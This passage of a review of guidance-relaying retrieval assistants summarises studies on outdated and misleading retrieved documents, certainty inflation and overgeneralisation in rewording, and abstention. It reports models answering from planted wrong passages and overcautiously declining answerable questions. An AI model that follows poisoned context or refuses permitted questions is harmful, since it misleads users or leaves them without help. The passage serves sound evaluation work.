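The difference in corpus is one likely reason for the disagreement. A collection that includes Wikipedia has far more ways to match the wrong meaning of "poison ivy" than a set of clinical guidelines does. A curated corpus also uses consistent terms and usually has one authoritative passage on each point.

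The source of the questions also matters. Kim and colleagues used questions not written to fit the corpus, so it may have lacked some of the facts needed to answer them. Even within that study, coverage was 14 points lower for exam questions than for patient questions. Bergamaschi and colleagues found that their system had more trouble locating the right guidance when a patient's symptoms could point to many conditions. Questions written from a guideline rarely pose this difficulty, because the writer already knows which condition the answer concerns.

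Hallucination rates for similar answers can also differ greatly depending on the grading procedure. In the first round of the German study, the surgeons reported hallucinations in 1.3% of Mistral's answers without the guideline, while the model judge later reported 36%. Vollmer and colleagues warn against comparing these rates directly, and the surgeons' overall rate was close to the judge's in a later round.

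Retrieval also had more room to improve answers in some studies than in others. GPT-4o included about two-thirds of the must-have statements without retrieval, whereas GPT-5.4 could not have supplied many of Oxford's local rules without it. Kim and colleagues graded answers against general medical knowledge, while the other three teams graded them mainly against the guideline. Good advice from another country's guideline might therefore score well with Kim and colleagues but badly with the other teams.

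No study varied these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. An operator's curated corpus resembles the one in the NICE study, but its users will ask questions more like those in the study by Kim and colleagues. Its search will probably perform somewhere between the results of the two studies, and the operator can find out where only by testing it with real users' questions.

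### Searching in a long conversation

These studies mostly tested one question at a time, but people often ask several. In *RAG in clinical practice*, Jung, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested whether earlier questions affect later answers. They used a European guideline on chronic heart disease and one question about drugs to prevent blood clots after bypass surgery. The system answered this question 100 times with no earlier conversation, then 100 times each after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 exchanges on related topics.

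The judge, GPT-5, flagged 5% of answers when there was no earlier conversation and 40% after 10 exchanges. The rate then stayed between 37% and 44%. The system searched using the whole conversation, and the results drifted towards the earlier topics. In one example, the search returned passages about patients who had undergone a different heart procedure and were taking other blood thinners.

The answering model also saw the earlier conversation, so the search may not explain the whole increase. Because the judge compared answers only with the retrieved passages, it would flag a correct statement if the search had missed the text supporting it. In the published example, Jung and colleagues say the answer misstated the strength of a recommendation, but the judge's reason was that the supplied text did not state the strength.

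Jung and colleagues suggest searching with the latest question alone. That would work for a question that makes sense by itself, but not for a follow-up such as "What if I have kidney disease?" An operator could have a model rewrite each follow-up as a full question before searching ("Can I take tesmarol for sciatica if I have kidney disease?"). This would keep the necessary context and leave out the rest of the conversation.

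### When the search returns old guidance

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official guidance or rules had changed in medicine, law, software and online platform policy. They identified questions that a model answered correctly without retrieval, then gave it one outdated document and counted how often its answer became wrong.

This happened to 30% of a Llama model's answers and 37% of a Qwen model's when the prompt didn't tell the models to trust the document. The rates rose to 66% and 75% when it told them to follow the document. This is a particular concern for guidance assistants, whose prompts usually contain a similar instruction. Newer models are also vulnerable. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after seeing an outdated document.

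In these tests, the models saw only the old document. An assistant whose search returned both editions could notice the conflict.

Ahmed and colleagues next tested whether dates would help. For 50 of the changes, they showed models the same old document and dated the question once before the guidance changed and once after. Dates alone had little effect. When the prompt also stated when the old guidance stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the right answer in all 50 cases. The largest Llama model switched in 47 when the information was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a small table. Smaller models improved less. The models only had to choose between two answers, which is easier than writing one, but the result supports having operators attach a line such as "This 12-week limit applied until 1 March 2026" to the old tesmarol passage.

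A method that ranked passages partly by date and looked for signs that newer guidance had replaced them reduced these errors by 4.6 to 10 points when the dates were accurate. But according to *TimelyRAG* (2026), reordering works only if the first search has found the current version, and many documents do not state when they took effect. Regulations often do, so the approach should suit legal guidance better than undated web pages.

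Deleting old versions is simpler, and it works if readers only ask about current rules. But someone asking about an earlier tax year needs that year's rules, and *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (2026), which concerns French tax law, notes that an index with only the current text cannot supply them. If the index keeps full copies of every version, the search returns near-duplicates unless the software filters them by date, as *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) explains. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports that VersionRAG, a system that records how versions relate to each other, reached 90% accuracy on a test of questions that depend on the version, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval.

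Outdated guidance can also come from the model's training. In the heart guideline study, 37 of the 606 claims the checker flagged followed a different edition from the one in the corpus. In the study by Bergamaschi and colleagues, searching the open web raised the share of answers that followed newly updated guidance by 4.6 points, but the models still did much better when the current guideline was in the prompt.

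### Longer prompts and repeated searches

Bergamaschi and colleagues found, as described earlier, that models did better with a condensed section than with the full article, so an operator who adds text to the prompt to avoid missing a passage may get worse answers. The German study fits this result. When Vollmer and colleagues gave DeepSeek the correct section directly, it scored 4.96 out of 5 for accuracy and the judge found no hallucinations. With the ordinary search, it scored 4.44 and the judge found hallucinations in 2% of its answers. They tried this with only one model.

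More text brings little benefit if the search already finds the right page. Lin and Du found that the right page was among the top five results for 88.9% of questions with whole pages and 87.9% with smaller passages, but the whole pages put nearly four times as much text in the prompt. When they limited the prompt to 4,000 characters, the smaller passages did clearly better, at 88.9% compared with 70.4%. Kim and colleagues found that ordinary retrieval lowered GPT-4o's scores on three of the five question sets at every number of passages from 1 to 32.

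The model can also search more than once, refining its query after reading the first results. This should help when a rule and its exception are on different pages, but there is little direct evidence from guidance assistants. In the test on company filings described earlier, systems that planned several searches beat a model given the whole document in its prompt. Eyre and colleagues tried a version of their antibiotic system with several processing stages, and the share of fully correct answers rose from 81% to 84%, or about two more answers out of 57.

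A well-prepared index can also work better than a search tool. When Lewis and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4 search NICE's website, its faithfulness score was 88.3%, compared with 58.9% from memory and 99.1% with their prepared passages.

The tool's design can limit what repeated searching finds. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) describes a tool that ranks guideline sections by short summaries instead of their full text. In its example, a section on severe high blood pressure has more than 5,000 characters, but its summary has about 250. If the summary leaves out an exception, a search for that exception may not find the section, however many times the model searches. The model must also detect that something is missing before it will search again, which is hard for the reasons given earlier.

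## Experiments on rewording

An assistant can retrieve exactly the right passage and still change its meaning by putting it into other words. Small changes matter in guidance because its authors use words such as "may" and "consider" to mark how sure they are and how strongly they recommend something. These invented examples show the main kinds of change:

| Change | Guidance | Assistant's version |
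|---|---|---|
| Certainty rises | Tesmarol may reduce pain. | Tesmarol reduces pain. |
| A recommendation gets stronger | Consider tesmarol for adults with sciatica. | Adults with sciatica should take tesmarol. |
| A condition disappears | Consider tesmarol, unless the patient has kidney disease. | Consider tesmarol. |
| A finding becomes a general rule | In one 6-week trial, adults who took tesmarol had less pain. | Tesmarol relieves sciatica. |
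| A number or negation shifts | Do not continue treatment beyond 6 weeks. | Continue treatment for at least 6 weeks. |

Two large experiments measured how often models change the stated certainty of claims and how often they turn findings into general rules. There is less evidence on how often they change the strength of recommendations.

### Changes in certainty

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies rewriting that is supposed to preserve meaning. In one example, a radiology report gave chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind a patient's breastbone. A model's paraphrase gave the disease as the cause. A doctor who read only the paraphrase might start treating a disease that the radiologist had merely suggested.

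Earlier software scored the certainty of each text separately, but it gave high scores to almost everything. Belem and colleagues instead had a judge, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the original with the rewritten version. The prompt called them "Text A" and "Text B", so the labels didn't reveal which was the original. The judge assessed the signs of certainty in each text, then chose a point on a five-point scale from "clearly A" to "clearly B". The team ran each comparison twice, with the order reversed, and counted the pair as a tie if the two verdicts pointed in opposite directions. They then calculated

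$$\text{certainty distortion}=\frac{\text{rewrites that sound more certain}+\text{rewrites that sound less certain}}{\text{all rewrites}}$$

To validate the judge, the team collected verdicts from 129 people on 240 pairs of texts. People agreed with each other only weakly (about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The judge's verdicts had a correlation of 0.47 with the group's average verdict, compared with 0.34 for a typical person's. The judge is therefore a reasonable guide to how a group of readers would take a text, although any single verdict could easily be wrong. Random errors by the judge could inflate the total number of changes, but they would add about equally to the increases and the decreases, so the direction of the changes is more reliable than their exact frequency.

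Five models each paraphrased 397 sentences about scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of which the team chose because they contained hedges. Each model also rewrote the scientific findings in the style of *The New York Times* and the medical sentences in simple language for patients. The first four columns of figures give the percentage of rewrites that changed certainty, and the last two give the number of increases in certainty for each decrease.

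| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | Medical, paraphrase | Medical, for patients | Increases per decrease, science | Increases per decrease, medical |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
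| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Average distortion across the four tasks ranged from 30% for GPT-5.4 nano to 49.4% for Llama. In both kinds of text, Claude, Gemini and Qwen raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Llama, the main exception, lowered the certainty of medical sentences more often than it raised it.

Belem and colleagues checked whether the imbalance arose because hedged sentences have more room to become certain than confident ones do. They compared equally large groups of low-certainty and high-certainty sentences. On the scientific findings, every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the least certain sentences but lowered the certainty of only 20% to 50% of the most certain ones.

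The news style encouraged stronger verbs such as "discovered", but the models changed certainty more often than journalists had. The same judge flagged a change in certainty in 23.9% of real news sentences about these findings, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% for the models. This is only a rough comparison, because the journalists may have had more context and different aims.

For four of the five models, rewriting X-ray reports for patients changed certainty less often than ordinary paraphrasing did. This is mildly reassuring for operators who want answers in plain language. However, an X-ray report describes one patient, whereas most guidance is general, like scientific findings. Belem and colleagues suggest that models may replace a general claim with a more familiar and more confident wording from their training. If so, the rate of changed certainty for guidance may be closer to the rate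 for scientific sentences, which was much higher.

Larger models were not consistently better. In news style, Claude Opus 4.7 changed certainty in 55.7% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the smaller Haiku, but the two were nearly equal in medical paraphrasing (27.4% and 29.1%). GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 nano in news style. Belem and colleagues found no meaningful link between a model's stated belief in a claim and the change it made, so models were not simply strengthening the claims they were inclined to accept.

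Assistants usually work from whole passages, so a test on longer texts is closer to how they are used. The same five models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims they carried over from 500 academic abstracts, and 2% to 5% of those from 800 medical reports. In the abstracts, increases in certainty were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. The team had not validated this version of the judge against human judgments, so these figures are less reliable than those for single sentences.

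#### Repeated paraphrase

Models may reword the same guidance several times. An operator might have one model summarise pages for the search index and another write the answer, and the user might then ask for a simpler version. To imitate this, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase its own output, for five rounds.

In medical text, Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of sentences more certain after one round of rewording and 40% after five. Across the models, this share grew by 13 to 20 percentage points from the first round to the fifth, while the share of sentences that had become less certain barely changed. With scientific findings, most of the change happened in the first round.

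The medical sentences had about three times as many hedging words per 100 words, so they had more hedges left to lose after the first round. Belem and colleagues offer this as a possible reason but did not test it. Heavily hedged guidance might lose hedges in the same way. An operator should therefore compare the final answer with the original guidance, because each edit may look harmless on its own.

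### When a finding becomes a general rule

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, examined scope instead of certainty. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. One of the originals reported that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo in young people. It specified two weekly doses, a period of 26 weeks and the other treatments the patients were taking. Llama 3.3 called the drug an effective and safe option for young people with type 2 diabetes, which left out the doses and the 26-week period and added a general assurance of safety.

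Two researchers coded a conclusion as generalised if it did at least one of the following:

- described a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective";
- reported a result in the present tense;
- recommended an action.

A third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them and agreed closely with the others.

The overgeneralisation rate is the share of summaries with a generalised conclusion minus the share of originals with one. For example, 20 of the 100 medical abstracts had a generalised conclusion and 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them did, so the model's rate was 45%. The table gives the rates on medical abstracts for the models that received all three prompts.

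| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request to work step by step | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69% | 56% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45% | 55% | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 26% | 48% | 67% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30% | 30% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14% | 17% | 26% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 19% | 4% |

Llama 3.3, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek had the highest rates of generalised conclusions, from 26% to 73% depending on the prompt. Asking for accuracy raised the rate for every model in the table except Claude. Across the study, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 1.9 times as high when the prompt asked for accuracy as with the plain request. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people who are told not to think of a pink elephant and then can't stop, but they present the comparison as an untested idea. They tried only one wording of the request for accuracy.

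#### Comparison with human summaries

For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries that medical experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for clinicians. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts', though this does not mean such conclusions were 4.85 times as common. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect.

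The comparison covered only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, so it left out Claude, which had done best on abstracts. The human writers were specialists writing for other specialists, and a university press office might generalise more.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), by contrast, cites studies in which people preferred model summaries overall and the model summaries contained fewer hallucinations than human ones. These findings are compatible with the less favourable ones, because a summary can apply a result too widely without inventing any facts.

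#### Is generalising an error?

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that a summary is supposed to drop detail and help readers make sense of a study. Abstracts in leading journals are unusually cautious, and the discussion sections of the same articles often generalise much further. Judging summaries against the abstract's wording therefore counts reasonable inferences as errors along with exaggerations. In Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, Peters says that generalising can seem helpful "until you realize it's changed the meaning of the original research".

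The objection is a good reason to be wary of the headline rates. In the detailed results for four older models, the number of overgeneralised summaries under every prompt equals the number that moved from past to present tense. This suggests that every overgeneralised summary included a change of tense. Changing "the drug reduced pain" to "the drug reduces pain" is usually less serious than losing a dose limit, but the coding gives both the same weight.

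The objection is weaker for an assistant that relays guidance. Its users want to know what the guidance recommends, and the experts who wrote it have already decided how far to generalise from the research. The rates don't carry over, because guidance is mostly in the present tense and already recommends actions. The loss of limits, as in the dulaglutide example, is more relevant. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) cites an earlier study in which summaries of medical evidence overgeneralised by leaving out attributes such as the subtype of a disease.

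Grawitch also tried the study's three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's article, using ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models did not reliably produce the same kinds of generalisation. He describes the test as anecdotal, and one article is too little evidence to show that newer models no longer have the problem.

### Newer models with several sources

Singha Roy and colleagues tested newer models for a related fault, which they call smoothing. A conclusion is smoothed if some of the evidence supports it but the evidence as a whole warrants something weaker or narrower. One report in their study contained the claim that a method of training AI on data held by separate institutions "fundamentally resolves" the problem of differences between their datasets. The evidence showed that the method reduces the problem, but performance still falls as the differences grow.

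The researchers had seven systems write reports with citations. For each main conclusion, one model call searched the cited documents for support, and another searched for evidence that limited or contradicted the conclusion. A judge then scored the conclusion for smoothing, from 1 (none) to 5. On 65 research questions, 29% of GPT-5.6 Luna's conclusions scored 3 or more, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research.

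A person scored a sample of the conclusions and gave 3 or above to only 62% of those the judge had scored that high. The two human annotators also disagreed fairly often about the exact score. The rates are therefore approximate, but scoring error can't easily explain a gap as wide as the one between Luna and Gemini.

Part of the fault lay in how little the systems read. Luna opened only 19% of the documents it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%, relying on search extracts for the rest. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore ran both models again with the full documents in the prompt and web search switched off. They also tried instructions to match the strength of each conclusion to the evidence. The share of conclusions scoring 3 or more was as follows:

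| What the model received | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Giving the model the right text helped only modestly until the prompt also included instructions for using it. The improved reports were longer than the originals, so the lower scores were not a result of writing less.

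A body of guidance should contain fewer conflicts than a research literature, so an assistant may smooth them over less often. But it faces a similar task when one page gives a rule and three others limit it.

### Instructions and settings

Belem and colleagues also found that specific instructions helped. For scientific text, telling the models to preserve the meaning, not hallucinate, and not change the certainty reduced distortion from 50.6% to 40.1% in paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% in news style.

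The first two instructions did little to reduce the tendency to raise certainty. The third roughly balanced increases and decreases, but about 40% of the rewrites still changed the level of certainty. This balance is little help to users, because an overcautious answer to one person doesn't correct an overconfident answer to another.

These results seem to conflict with Peters and Chin-Yee's finding that their accuracy prompt backfired. This may be because "do not change the certainty" specifies one fault, while "do not introduce any inaccuracies" leaves the model to work out what counts as inaccurate. But "do not hallucinate" is also general, and it did not backfire. The difference may instead come from the models or from what each team measured. An operator should test the exact instruction on the exact model before relying on it.

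The studies also disagree about temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness a model uses in choosing words. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7, and recommend the lower setting. Belem and colleagues found that greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, increased certainty distortion by 9% to 20%. Most of the additional changes made the text sound more certain.

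Both findings may be right, because the teams tested different models, and one measured scope while the other measured certainty. A temperature of 0 makes answers more repeatable, which is useful for testing, but an operator can't assume it also makes them more faithful.

### Recommendation strength, numbers and translation

A guideline panel may be sure that a drug works and still recommend it only weakly, with a word like "consider", because the benefit is small or patients differ in how they feel about the side effects. The certainty measure therefore doesn't directly test whether a model turns "consider" into "should".

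Peters and Chin-Yee's third category, recommending an action, comes closer. In one example, a paper said its results supported the Mediterranean diet for people who already had heart disease. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that doctors should consider the diet "a preferred dietary approach" for such patients.

Changes like this were rare among the older models, the only ones for which there is a detailed breakdown. With the plain request, GPT-4 Turbo turned a description into a recommendation in 5 of 200 summaries and did the reverse in 7. With the accuracy request, the figures were 10 and 8. These small numbers show no clear tendency towards stronger advice. But the originals were research abstracts, and the coding recorded only whether a text recommended an action, so it would miss a change from "consider" to "must".

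Many guidelines also grade the evidence behind each recommendation. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) reports that researchers could recover the strength of evidence from models' internal representations but not from the grades the models stated. An assistant should therefore copy the guideline's own grade instead of producing one. Quoting the whole recommendation would avoid the risk of rewording it.

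Turning numbers into words carries a similar risk. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models sets of simulated predictions. The models had to describe the likelihood of an event with one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and the uncertainty of the prediction with one of seven others. They generally chose the same phrase when asked again, but did not reliably choose stronger phrases for higher numbers, especially when describing uncertainty.

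Giving the models the summary figures directly, so they had no statistics to work out, did not solve the problem. The nine models were mostly small, but included GPT-5.4. If the guidance gives a risk of 1 in 100, keeping the number in the answer is safer.

Belem and colleagues tested only English, and they note that hedging conventions vary considerably between languages. They cite Mohamed and colleagues (2025), who studied how facts and meaning drift when models translate a text repeatedly but did not measure certainty. An operator that offers answers in several languages therefore needs reviewers who can compare the translated wording with the original recommendation.

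### Leaderboards for answers from a supplied document

Public leaderboards compare how well models stick to a document in the prompt. Google DeepMind designed one of them, FACTS Grounding, and Kaggle, a Google company, runs the evaluations. The benchmark has 1,719 examples, each with a document, a request that calls for a long answer, and an instruction to use only that document (Google DeepMind, 2024). Automated judges check whether the answer addresses the request and whether the document supports it.

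In a later version with improved judges, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, reported these scores:

| Model | Score in December 2025 |
|---|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |

By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.2%, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko. Newer flagship models may have changed the order. The top score in December 2024 was higher, at 83.6%, but the judges have changed, so the difference doesn't show that models have become worse.

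Scores from the same version are easier to compare, and they show that a newer model can do worse at this task. Gemini 3 Pro had the best average across the four FACTS tests but scored 5 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro on grounding. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5. An operator that switches to a newer model for better general performance could therefore make its assistant less faithful.

A grounding score also combines different faults, so an operator can't tell from it whether a model invents doses or drops hedges. Like the faithfulness scores described earlier, it may not detect when a model leaves out a condition.

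Vectara, a company that sells retrieval-augmented generation software, runs another leaderboard. According to Vectara, models summarise articles from an unpublished collection, which makes it harder for developers to train on the test. Vectara also built a judge called FaithJudge, which *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) presents as a response to the limits of existing hallucination detectors. FaithJudge uses examples of hallucinations that people have marked. Its leaderboard covers question answering as well as summaries, which makes it closer to the work of a guidance assistant than a test of summaries alone.

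## Experiments on questions the guidance does not answer

Sometimes the guidance does not contain an answer, so no search or wording can produce a faithful one. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) estimated how often this happens with an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that searches 87 guideline documents. Ren tested it with 312 cases written by nurses in Kenya. For 3.5% of the cases, seven search methods together found no relevant passage. For another 7.1%, they found only passages that lacked complete, specific information. Judging by these searches, the documents did not fully cover about one case in ten.

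### Five kinds of gap

The right response depends on why the guidance doesn't answer the question. The examples below use the tesmarol recommendation, which covers adults with sciatica, excludes people with kidney disease and limits treatment to 6 weeks.

| Gap | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| The guidance is silent | "Can I drink alcohol while taking tesmarol?" | Abstain, and refer the reader to a pharmacist |
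| It answers only part | "How long can I take tesmarol, and can I drink alcohol?" | Give the 6-week limit, and say that the guidance found does not cover alcohol |
| It covers a neighbouring population | "Can my 15-year-old take tesmarol for sciatica?" | Say that the recommendation is for adults, abstain on teenagers, and refer the reader to a doctor |
| It conflicts with itself | "How long can I take it?", when one current page gives 6 weeks and another gives 8 | Report both limits, and refer the reader to someone who can settle the question |
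| It needs a fact about the reader | "Can I take tesmarol for my sciatica?" | Ask whether the reader is an adult and has kidney disease |

A partial answer needs to name the part it leaves out, since incomplete answers were a common fault in the testing of GOV.UK Chat.

If a guideline doesn't mention alcohol, a reader can't know whether the experts behind it considered alcohol at all. An assistant overextends the guidance if it treats the omission as permission ("There is no restriction on alcohol") or as a warning ("Alcohol is not recommended"). An omission does rule something out when the document states that its list is complete. For example, if a tax page states that only the listed expenses qualify, an unlisted expense does not.

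The assistant also can't be sure that the guidance doesn't answer a question. The search may have missed the right page, or the operator may have left out a document, as Lewis and colleagues did with NICE's appraisals of new medicines. It is therefore safer for the assistant to say "I could not find guidance on alcohol" than "the guidance does not cover alcohol".

Missing facts about the reader are easy to overlook because the answer can still match the source. *PassiveQA* (Baidya, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks a legal assistant, "Am I entitled to redundancy pay?" The assistant finds the right clause and replies that employees are entitled to it after two years of continuous service, but this person has worked there for fourteen months. The assistant should have asked how long they had worked there, or at least put the condition first: "Only if you have worked there for two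 years." Stating the conditions is quicker when there are one or two, but asking works better when there are many.

Baidya tested whether systems could choose correctly between answering, asking and abstaining. Three versions of retrieval-augmented generation made the right choice only 34% to 38% of the time. They declined fewer than 14% of the questions they should have declined, and usually answered instead. A version with a more elaborate search hallucinated more often than the basic one (51.7% compared with 42.7%), perhaps because better-matched passages made an answer look better supported than it was.

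### Recognising that the text is not enough

To abstain at the right time, an assistant has to distinguish text that answers the question from text that is only on the same subject. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieved text as sufficient if it supports a plausible, definite answer to the question. Incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory text is insufficient. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question "What country does Ali live in?", because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

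The definition doesn't require the answer to be true, so software can apply it to live questions without being given the right answer. A Gemini model labelled 115 difficult test cases with 93% accuracy. But the superseded page that allows 12 weeks of tesmarol would count as sufficient for a question about the time limit, so a sufficiency check can catch missing guidance but not outdated guidance.

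Joren and colleagues used these labels to sort questions from three public test sets. Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 did well when the text was sufficient. When it was not, they often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Leading models were still right on 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient text, so blocking all such answers would have discarded many correct ones. The team instead used both the sufficiency label and the model's confidence to decide when to abstain. This raised the share of correct answers by 2% to 10% among the questions the models answered.

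That compromise suits a general question-answering system better than one that relays guidance, because readers can't tell which unsupported answers happen to be right.

Models respond to missing evidence to some extent. On questions that needed several documents, *The RAT* (2026) found that models abstained most often when the search found none of the relevant documents, less often when it found some, and least often when it found all of them. The search's similarity scores are a poor substitute for the model's judgement. Ren tried screening out weak passages in the Zanzibar system by setting a minimum score. The strictest cut-off discarded about three-quarters of the passages with complete, specific information, and most of the passages it kept lacked such information.

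#### Declining for the right reason

Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, tested whether models could also identify what was wrong. They took questions that models could answer and introduced one of six flaws:

- an ambiguity;
- a contradiction, such as revenue of both $10 million and $12 million;
- missing information;
- a false premise in the question;
- the wrong level of detail, such as two people's salaries when the question asks for a city's average income;
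- a request for an opinion or prediction that facts cannot settle.

Each flaw came in three strengths. A model should have answered despite the mildest version and declined the other two, giving the right reason.

The best refusal accuracy was 73.0% with a single document (Claude Sonnet 4) and 47.4% with several documents (DeepSeek-R1). These figures understate how often models declined, because a refusal with the wrong reason counted as a failure. The reason matters in practice because an assistant should ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous but show both statements when the guidance contradicts itself. Models tended to label other flaws as missing information, which would lead an assistant to send people elsewhere when it could have helped them.

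With single documents, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have declined, but it also declined more than 60% of those it should have answered. Models that wrongly answered fewer questions tended to wrongly decline more (a correlation of −0.78). The answerable questions all had a mild flaw, so GPT-4o would probably decline a smaller share of ordinary questions.

### What an instruction to abstain can do

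One sentence in the prompt can prevent many of the simplest failures. For *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) wrote three-part questions and gave two models reference text that covered one, two or all of the parts. In one scenario, a visa applicant asks whether they must pay Britain's health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether their family is covered. One version of the text says that the surcharge is payable and that family members have the same entitlement as the main visa holder. It does not say what the payment covers, so a model may conclude without support that healthcare is free for them all.

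The basic prompt told the model only that it was an advisory assistant and that the guidance was its reference material. The second prompt also told it to answer only from that material and to say when the material did not cover part of the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded each part of the answers, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 then graded them again.

| Result | Claude Haiku 4.5, basic prompt | Claude Haiku 4.5, with instruction | Llama 3.1 8B, basic prompt | Llama 3.1 8B, with instruction |
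|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Uncovered parts answered anyway | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Covered parts left unanswered | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |
| Covered parts with an unsupported addition, first judge | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| Covered parts with an unsupported addition, second judge | 56% | 17% | 41% | 19% |

With the instruction, most of the remaining faults were distortions. For example, where the text said that most programmes required an English test score of 6.5, a model answered that "the score needed is 6.5". The two judges disagreed widely about how common these faults were, and Mohammadi also found them the hardest to label consistently.

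Ragas, the claim-checking tool, was unsuitable for this test. It marked down all 20 answers in a sample, including five that Mohammadi considered clean, partly because it treats "I don't have that information" as an unsupported claim. An operator who tunes an assistant to maximise its Ragas score could discourage it from admitting when it lacks information.

This pilot had 30 cases, and one person wrote both the cases and the grading rules. The rules also accepted silence about parts of a question that the guidance did not cover, although readers need to know those parts remain unanswered. Even so, the drop from 71% and 90% to almost nothing is too large for grading differences to explain. This result is evidence against Baidya's claim that only further training can teach a model when to abstain, at least for short texts with clear gaps.

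#### Harder gaps

Instructions had much less effect in *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which used 983 test cases built from the logs of business systems. On 227 questions that the retrieved documents did not answer, the best of 13 models, Claude Opus 4.5, correctly declined to answer 42.7%, and the worst declined 6.6%. On 309 questions with conflicting documents, the best model recognised 44.3% of the conflicts.

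Some of the prompts told the model how to handle gaps or conflicts. All 13 models recognised conflicts more often with such instructions, but only two were significantly better at declining unanswerable questions. Miao and colleagues suggest that a contradiction is visible in the text, whereas a gap requires the model to judge whether the evidence is enough. The questions asked with these instructions differed from those asked without them, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the result.

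The results probably differ from the pilot's for several reasons. Mohammadi used short texts and a simple prompt, while Miao and colleagues used documents on closely related matters and prompts with many other requirements, such as formatting rules. An instruction to abstain may no longer work once an operator's prompt has grown to several pages.

#### Missing and misleading text

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) compared missing evidence with misleading evidence for the same questions. In one version, the model saw related passages but none that supported the answer. In another, one passage gave a wrong answer. For example, a passage about the singer Tami Lynn kept her biography but replaced her name with "Anne Archer".

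Three small models had instructions to abstain if the text did not contain enough information. When the evidence was missing, they answered at most 1% of the questions. When it was misleading, they answered 41.6% on average, and 63% of those answers repeated the false name planted in the text. Asking the models to reason about the evidence first lowered the answer rate only to 37.8%. The instruction was about whether the text was sufficient, and a passage that names the wrong singer, for example, does contain an answer.

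Setiawan also had the models answer from memory and abstain if that answer conflicted with the one from the passage. This cut the rate on misleading text to 13.3%, but the models declined to answer half of the questions they had previously answered correctly from good passages.

These models had 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better. But asking a model to overrule a wrong page from memory would make it less faithful to all the other pages, so it is better for the operator to remove the wrong page.

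### Gaps in three commercial systems

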